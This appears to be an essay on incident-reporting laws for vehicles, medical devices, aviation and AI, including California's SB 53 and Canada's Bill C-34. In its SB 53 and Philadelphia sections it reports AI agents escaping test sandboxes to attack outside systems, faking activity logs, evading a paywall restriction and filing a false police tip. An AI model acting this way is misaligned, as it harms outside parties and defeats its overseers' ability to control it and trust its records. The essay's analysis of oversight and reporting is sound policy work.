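The number of reports also depends on which incidents a company can detect. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA's first figures, published a year later, listed 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance. Tesla had reported 273 of them and Honda 90.

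NHTSA warned against using these figures to rank manufacturers. Tesla had many cars with such systems on the road. Its cars also send crash data to the company automatically, whereas another manufacturer might not hear about a crash until a customer complains. A manufacturer that monitored its cars more closely would have had more crashes to report even if its cars were equally safe.

The order avoids one difficulty that AI incident laws create. A serious crash is reportable if the driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The manufacturer doesn't have to decide whether the software caused the crash, so there is less room for dispute about whether to report it.

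In June 2025 NHTSA raised its threshold for reporting crashes. Companies no longer have to report a minor automated-vehicle crash that causes less than $1,000 of damage, or a driver-assistance crash just because the car was towed. They also have five days instead of one to report a serious crash. The higher threshold removes reports of less serious crashes but keeps those of deaths and serious injuries. Because companies now have to report fewer kinds of crashes, a drop in the number of reports after June 2025 doesn't show that the cars became safer.

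A company can also meet the deadline and leave out the worst part. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash but not the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. An AI developer's report about events on its own servers would be much harder to check than a report about a crash on a city street in front of witnesses.

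### Medical devices

A regulator can receive many reports and still miss serious failures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million reports a year about deaths, injuries and malfunctions that may involve medical devices. In 1986, before hospitals had a federal duty to report, government auditors found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of the device problems in hospitals. They also found that hospitals were less likely to report a problem the more serious it was.

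That figure is old, but delays persist among manufacturers, who do have a duty to report. In the *BMJ*, Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined 4.4 million manufacturer reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% met the 30-day deadline and 14% were late. The rest had missing or invalid dates, so it is unknown whether they were on time.

The FDA tried to reduce the volume of reports by letting some manufacturers file summaries of familiar problems, which it kept in a database closed to the public. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had been reported there since 2016. The public database for 2016 listed 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the closed one held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who checked the public figures would have thought the staplers much safer than they were. The FDA ended the programme in 2019.

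### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a confidential reporting system. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The FAA generally won't fine or suspend a pilot who made an unintentional mistake and reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. In recent years, NASA has received around 100,000 reports a year.

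Some of these reports are defensive too, since filing one protects the pilot. That does little harm, because NASA's analysts can skip trivial reports and nobody sends the police to a pilot's home over one. But people choose whether to report, so nobody can tell from the totals how often a mistake happens.

AI developers have a similar need to learn from each other. All four break-ins that Anthropic has found in its own models' tests happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Another developer using that partner would want to know. But NASA's system mainly protects individual pilots. A similar system for AI could let an engineer admit a mistake without losing her job, but her company would still fear the attorney general.

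### SB 53's first year

California has not yet had to publish any figures on the incident reports it receives under SB 53. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send anonymised, aggregated reports to the Legislature and the governor, according to the text of the law published by CounselStack. The incident reports themselves are exempt from public records requests, according to the bill text on Sidley's website.

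The law's reporting requirement did not cover the most serious known incident of its first year, in which OpenAI's agents made more than 17,000 automated actions against Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

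*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the attack probably fell outside the law. California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a critical safety incident, and three of its four categories require actual harm. The attack could therefore qualify only under the fourth, deception of the developer, which counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

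Each condition is open to dispute. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the attack as exempt because it began in a safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena disagree because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. In July, they were less sure that the models had deceived anyone. In late August, outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to show. The catastrophic-risk condition would still be hard to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

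The state official gave his verdict before the investigators published their findings. A developer may similarly have to decide whether an incident is reportable before it has the facts it needs to tell. Arnold and Llerena object that the law puts these steps in the wrong order, because a report is supposed to produce those facts. The law's preamble, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describes incident reports as a way to inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". But the law's definition of an incident usually requires an injury, so the reports do little to warn the authorities of emerging risks.

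Other incidents may have stayed secret. Reuters linked OpenAI to a hijacking of a German website by autonomous agents in May 2026, which the company had not disclosed. Mission Local notes that SB 53 didn't cover that incident either. OpenAI let the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack examine only 18 days, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

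### How many reports would a broader law bring?

Anthropic's search of its own records gives a rough idea of how much the definition matters. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three in which Claude had reached the open internet and accessed outsiders' systems, according to Fortune (2026). The search missed some transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth case, from January, that the company discovered only in August.

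Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

| What a law might require Anthropic to report | Cases in the search |
|---|---|
| Death, injury or catastrophic harm | None known |
| Break-ins to outside systems | 4 |
| Any transcript with signs of internet access | 9.2 million |

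No legislator has proposed the last rule, and it would be absurd. But a company that had to report any "sign" of lost control within a day or two might report many cases it hadn't had time to check, as British organisations did with data breaches.

A law that covered every real break-in would bring a manageable number of reports. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Even if the true number were ten times higher, that would mean several hundred reports a year, which a small team could read. By comparison, OpenAI alone sends NCMEC several hundred reports of child abuse material a day.

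The EU's rules for high-risk systems could bring many more reports once they apply. They cover far more companies than the American laws, and they include breaches of fundamental rights that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". If software that screens job applicants disadvantages women, the company may not know whether to count one incident or one for every woman it rejected. It would have 15 days to decide and would face no fine for an honest mistake, so it might well report doubtful cases. Over-reporting of the British kind is therefore more likely in the EU than in California.

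In November 2026 California's government recommended requiring more incident reports and proposed letting the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Each proposal may be sensible, but together they would require companies to file more reports while making each report riskier to file. The state also wants mandatory independent testing, which would make unreported incidents more likely to be discovered and so make it riskier not to report them.

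According to Constantin (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026), OpenAI opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it. A company that has already disclosed its failures has less to lose from a law that forces its competitors to disclose theirs. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53, also concludes that California will have to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

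### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, filling in a form to indicate that it might have information about one. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

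Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police were angry about the months-long delay. They had reason to be, because a more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person or given a grieving family false hope.

SB 53 wouldn't have required a report, because the tip injured nobody and had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A broader law might not have shortened the delay, because incident deadlines usually run from the day the company discovers the event. If Anthropic had found the tip in early October, it could have met a 72-hour deadline even though the police had waited nearly twelve weeks. To shorten that wait, a law would have to require companies to look for such events.

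The tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic disclosed two days after it told the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups, including cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. The company considers them much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Without the names, the account is hard for outsiders to check.

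### What happens to internal monitoring?

A company that must report every incident it finds has a reason to find fewer, as companies that must report child abuse images do. Suppose two developers each have 100 reportable incidents a year. One has good monitoring and catches 80, and the other catches 20. The first files four times as many reports, so it looks four times as dangerous. If each report costs $200,000 in staff time, legal fees and lost business, the first developer's 60 extra reports cost it $12 million a year.

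Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company has to report only what an assessment reveals, and no law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company benefits from doing a poor one or none. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify critical incidents, but it doesn't specify how thoroughly they must look for them.

Anthropic has so far done the opposite of what this argument predicts. After the July incidents, it widened its searches and built a classifier to detect models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Developers also have other reasons to monitor, since they don't want their models attacking other companies. But nothing Anthropic found seems to have triggered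 a legal duty to report, so its behaviour doesn't show what it would do under a broader law.

The effect also depends on whether a law requires companies to report only harm or also blocked attempts. If only harm is reportable, a company whose classifier blocks an escape avoids both a scandal and a report, so the law encourages companies to build classifiers. If blocked escapes are reportable too, regulators learn about dangers before anyone gets hurt, but the company has to file a report each time its classifier blocks one. Aviation collects near-miss reports successfully because pilots lose very little by reporting them.

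### Reports from outsiders

People outside the company that developed an AI system can also notice when it fails. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its servers days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. Victims and independent researchers don't have the developer's reasons to stay silent. California's confidential reporting portal accepts reports from both developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

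Outsiders often don't know where to send a report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers had never heard of the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

There can be too many reports and too few at the same time, with one company receiving five reports of the same flaw while another receives none. A trick that gets past the safeguards of several chatbots can affect every developer, but the recipients of a report seldom pass it on, and a researcher may have to fill in a separate form for each company. One form in the survey had seven fields and another had 53. A short form is easier to complete, but most systems collect little more than the model's name. A developer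 may also need to know the version and whether the user reached the model through a website or another company's product.

Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several developers and databases. It has six required fields, plus others that depend on the type of flaw. Sharing one form should reduce duplicated work for researchers, but it will probably increase the number of reports each company receives, including weak ones. The form also can't reveal incidents that only the developer's own staff could have seen.

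## How could a reporting law limit false alarms without missing more?

A law can reduce false alarms by making companies less afraid to dismiss weak suspicions. But some weak suspicions are correct, so companies would also fail to report a larger number of dangerous users. To reduce both errors, the law has to help someone judge cases more accurately.

### A narrow trigger

A law could require companies to report a threat only if it names a victim, a weapon and a date. Companies could not then be fined for ignoring vaguer remarks, so they would have less reason to report them.

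When New South Wales raised its threshold for reporting child abuse, reports fell immediately, but many professionals kept reporting weaker cases. An AI company could adapt faster because it can rewrite its reviewers' instructions in a day, but the reviewers might still be afraid of dismissing someone who later attacks.

A trigger this narrow could also miss cases like Tumbler Ridge, because it would bring back the kind of standard that failed there and that OpenAI has since loosened.

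The law could instead use a broader trigger that is still specific. It might list signs a reviewer can check, such as a named target, access to a weapon, a date or a return to the subject after a ban, and require a report when any two are present. Nobody has tested such a list, and it could still cause false alarms about fiction, since a crime novelist's plot could easily contain every sign.

Outsiders can't check whether the list would have covered the Tumbler Ridge account. When British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced the province's lawsuit against OpenAI in California, she said the company had refused to give the provincial government the messages (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

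Companies could still choose to report threats that don't trigger the reporting duty. Canadian privacy law allows disclosure without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The health ethicist Bélisle-Pipon (2026) argues in *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada’s AI Regulation Failure* that this exception suits clear-cut crises, and that a foreign company unsure whether it applies will tend to stay silent. He wants the law to say explicitly when AI companies may disclose a conversation. That would make reporting safer for companies, even when the report is weak.

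### Protecting a decision not to report

American child abuse laws protect only good-faith reports, but a law for AI companies could also protect good-faith decisions not to report. To see how much this matters, take a company that loses $1,000 when it reports a harmless user and $1 million when it fails to report a dangerous one. It saves money by reporting anyone whose probability of being dangerous is above

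$1,000 / ($1,000 + $1,000,000) ≈ 0.1%.

Now let the law protect any reasonable decision not to report, and let the company expect this defence to succeed nine times out of ten. A miss then costs it $100,000 on average, and the threshold rises to

$1,000 / ($1,000 + $100,000) ≈ 1%.

To use the defence, however, the company must record its reasons whenever it dismisses a case. If each record costs D, the threshold becomes

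($1,000 − D) / $101,000.

The threshold is only 0.5% if each record costs $500, and zero if it costs $1,000, in which case the company reports everyone despite the protection. American banks complained about this kind of paperwork, so the law would have to accept a short note.

The table applies these thresholds to 10,000 users whom a classifier has flagged. Of these, 6,000 have a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, 3,000 a 0.7% chance, 900 a 5% chance and 100 a 50% chance. About 128 of the 10,000 users are dangerous.

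| Rule | Threshold | Users reported | Dangerous users reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.1% | 10,000 | 128 | 1.3% |
| Protection, $500 per record | 0.5% | 4,000 | 116 | 2.9% |
| Protection, almost no paperwork | 1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9.5% |

With almost no paperwork, the protection keeps nearly 9,000 harmless users from being reported, but it also leaves another 33 dangerous users unreported. The police may still find a larger number of dangerous users with the protection if their time is limited. If they can investigate only 1,000 people and choose at random from the 10,000 reported without the protection, they will investigate about 13 dangerous users. With the protection, they will investigate all 95 dangerous users who are reported. If they could investigate all 10,000 people, they would find 33 more dangerous users without the protection.

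Companies could abuse this protection, for example by having a model write a plausible excuse for every dismissal, so it should depend on a standard that someone outside the company has approved. A court could instead check whether the company had followed its own rules, which is roughly how Geist thinks people should judge OpenAI's decision on the Tumbler Ridge account. But OpenAI may have followed its rules perfectly, since it says the account did not meet its standard for reporting. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy accepts that an unannounced police visit can harm a young person, but it similarly says that weighing this harm "cannot be a company's unilateral call".

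Canada's Bill C-34 has a due-diligence defence. If Parliament added a duty to notify the police to the same law, the defence would presumably cover that duty too. The company would have to prove it was diligent, so it would need records. The defence also might not help in a foreign court, such as the one in California where British Columbia has sued.

### Judging a pattern instead of one miss

Lawmakers can also lower the fines for misses. Geist (2026) notes in *Everything All At Once* that Bill C-34's maximum administrative penalty is 3% of worldwide revenue, half the 6% in the government's previous online harms bill. Halving the cost of a miss roughly doubles the threshold at which a company acts. But 3% of revenue is still far more than what a company loses by interrupting a harmless chat.

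A law could also penalize a company only if it repeatedly misjudges cases. Reviewers could then dismiss a doubtful case without exposing the company to a huge fine. FinCEN has proposed something similar for banks, but the rule isn't in force yet. Germany's NetzDG reserved its largest fines for systematic failures, and social networks left up most of the posts users complained about. This is mildly encouraging, although nobody knows what the networks would have done under a stricter law.

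Serious threats may be too rare to show whether a company's reviewers have good judgement. Imagine that ten dangerous users reach a company's reviewers each year and that good reviewers miss 20% of them on average. Good reviewers would still miss four or more in about one year out of eight through bad luck alone. A regulator who treated four misses as proof of poor judgement would sometimes punish a good company.

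A regulator could test reviewers by giving them old cases whose outcomes the police know, mixed with harmless ones and with the names removed. This would measure both false alarms and missed threats, so a company couldn't pass by reporting everybody. Reviewers might be more careful if they recognised the test, so the regulator would have to hide the test cases among their regular cases.

A rule that punishes only patterns of bad decisions could also leave the victims of one terrible decision without compensation. The law could avoid this by keeping ordinary liability for reckless decisions.

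### Making careless reports expensive

Takáts suggested charging banks a fee for each report. Without any protection for dismissals, a fee of about $9,000 per report would be needed to raise the threshold in the example from 0.1% to 1%. At its recent pace of about 800 referrals a year, OpenAI would pay roughly $7 million a year, which it could easily afford. But a small company might stop looking for dangerous users.

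The law could instead charge only for reports that prove wrong, but this would punish honest mistakes, and the police often can't tell whether a threat was real. A similar penalty in Fiala and Husovec's experiment seems to have reduced one error and increased the other. An AI company that feared penalties for both errors might ban a worrying user and tell nobody. Bélisle-Pipon argues that OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge account dealt with the company's liability but left a person with violent thoughts cut off from help.

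Penalizing badly prepared reports would be safer. The law could require a company to send the relevant conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and the user's IP address, and to say whether an employee had read the exchange. A company could avoid the penalty by filling in the form properly, so it would have little reason to withhold a sound report. Under such a rule, Amazon would have paid heavily for its million reports without an image or hash. The rule wouldn't stop companies from sending complete reports about harmless people, but the police could dismiss those faster.

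### Experts between the company and the police

Bélisle-Pipon proposes that AI companies send their most worrying cases to an independent commission, where trained threat assessors would decide what to do. He objects that OpenAI left a nearly clinical judgement to engineers and content moderators. That criticism is weaker now because O'Leary says mental health and behavioural experts help the company assess difficult cases.

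Diab compares the idea to FINTRAC, the Canadian agency that receives banks' reports and decides which to pass on to the police. He thinks such a body could reduce over-reporting and make the decisions more accountable. But he thinks the underlying problem would remain, because companies would still have to scan everyone's conversations and the experts would still see only fragments of a user's life.

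The body would probably receive more weak reports than the police do now. A mistaken report to a panel of experts is less likely to bring armed officers to a user's door, so the company faces less risk of lawsuits and bad publicity. The company would therefore lower its threshold for reporting, and the experts would have to apply a much stricter one.

In the earlier example of a duty to report threats, a company referred 794 dangerous users and 90,000 harmless ones. If experts reviewed these cases first and passed on 95% of the dangerous users and 2% of the harmless ones, the police would receive reports on 754 dangerous users and 1,800 harmless ones. The share of reported users who were dangerous would rise from 0.9% to 30%, but the experts would wrongly dismiss 40 dangerous users. At half an hour per case, the reviews would take about 45,000 hours a year, or the work of 27 full-time staff.

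That is affordable, but referrals can surge after a notorious attack, as happened with Britain's Prevent programme. Delays would also do more harm than they do at FINTRAC, because a threat against a school can't wait a month, as a suspicious bank transfer often can. The body would need spare staff and somebody on duty at night.

Giving the experts access to police records and gun licences would partly answer Diab's objection about fragments. They could then recognise a user whom police had visited several times, as police had the Tumbler Ridge attacker. But a public body would also be searching the records of thousands of harmless people, so the law would have to limit how long that body kept the results.

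Bill C-34's Digital Safety Commission would not triage reports, and it would be better for a separate agency to do so. The Commission could fine companies, so if it also assessed threats, they might send it every doubtful case to look careful.

### Telling companies what happened

The police could help a company better estimate who is dangerous by telling it what each referral led to, though this wouldn't change the company's penalties. If the company's reviewers had given each of 80 users a 50% chance of being dangerous and the police confirmed threats from only eight, the reviewers were probably far too suspicious. With so few cases, the true share of dangerous users could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 19%, still well below 50%.

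The argument for giving reporters feedback rests mainly on evidence from systems that gave them little. Professionals in New South Wales and banks in the United States heard little about their reports and kept sending weak ones, though nobody has shown that feedback would have changed this. O'Leary describes OpenAI's planned contacts with the Canadian police as a way to send officers information quickly, and doesn't mention the police telling OpenAI the results.

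Feedback covers only the people a company refers, so it can't show whom the company missed. It could also lead the company to copy police mistakes. If officers investigate some groups more thoroughly, they will confirm more threats from those groups, and the company may start to treat those users as more dangerous.

Feedback from the police also raises a privacy problem, because someone the police have cleared may not want OpenAI to know about the investigation. The police could report results for batches of, say, 20 users, which would protect individuals but make the feedback less useful.

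### Checking conversations that nobody flagged

To estimate how many dangerous users its classifier misses, a company has to examine conversations that the classifier didn't flag. The police can check whether each known attacker used a chatbot, but that leaves out people who planned violence and never carried it out. Reviewing earlier flags can't find users the classifier never flagged, though it might find cases that staff misjudged. In March 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said OpenAI would apply its new standard to previously flagged cases, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. OpenAI did not confirm this to BetaKit.

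Auditors can use a simple random sample to find cases a classifier missed when the problem is fairly common. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning and the classifier recognises 90% of them, a sample of 100,000 unflagged users should include about 15 that it missed. Planned violence is much rarer. In the earlier example, the classifier missed 90 dangerous users among about 900 million people, so auditors would have to check about 100 million people to find ten.

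Auditors can reduce this number by sampling mostly from users who scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to represent all users. If 60 of the 90 missed users were among the 600,000 with the highest unflagged scores, a sample of 100,000 from that group should contain about ten. A language model could read the sample first and pass suspicious conversations to human auditors, but it might miss the same threats as the classifier.

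Regular audits would make it harder for a company to avoid liability by not looking for dangerous conversations, because they would reveal how many its classifier missed. But families could use the results in court, as the Raines used the classifier's flags. Companies would resist audits unless the law limited that use, much as aviation rules protect pilots who report their own mistakes. Those limits could also deprive families of evidence that a company knew its classifier was bad.

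The strongest objection is that auditors would read private conversations of people whom nobody suspects. Canada's constitution requires a law that authorises a search to be reasonable and to intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary, according to the Charter Statement on Bill C-34, which the justice minister tabled in October 2026. A regulator-ordered audit might have to pass that test. Removing names would help, but auditors who found an imminent threat would need some way to identify the user.

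Bill C-34 offers no obvious way to do such an audit. Companies must list the data behind their safety plans, and the regulator can give accredited outsiders access to that list, but the list doesn't include the conversations themselves.

### Publishing the standard instead of imposing a duty

If companies only had to publish their standards and yearly totals, as Geist prefers, they would not be fined for missing a threat, so they would have less reason to report weak suspicions. They could still lose users' trust if their standards looked careless. Geist notes that the Canadian government kept to this approach in Bill C-34 despite pressure for mandatory reporting. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian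 Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy also prefers disclosure and independent oversight to a law built around police reports. It argues that calling the police is a last resort, and that regulators should pay more attention to how companies design their chatbots. Diab proposes that governments negotiate voluntary standards with each major developer. These would be quicker to set up than legislation but easier for a company to abandon.

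Bill C-34 could still encourage over-reporting. The minister must begin a review of the law within three years of the review clause taking effect, and every five years after that. Under the House of Commons of Canada text, the review's report must assess how well companies' measures ensure that dangerous content reaches the police, and recommend whether to make notification compulsory. It doesn't have to consider how many notifications concerned harmless people. A company that wants to avoid a legal duty therefore has a reason to notify the police more often before the review.

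Publishing outcomes alongside the totals would reduce this incentive, because a company with many baseless referrals would no longer look diligent. The new regulator could require this without another act of Parliament, since the bill lets it add to the information that companies must include in their safety plans. But companies could provide the outcomes only if the police told them.
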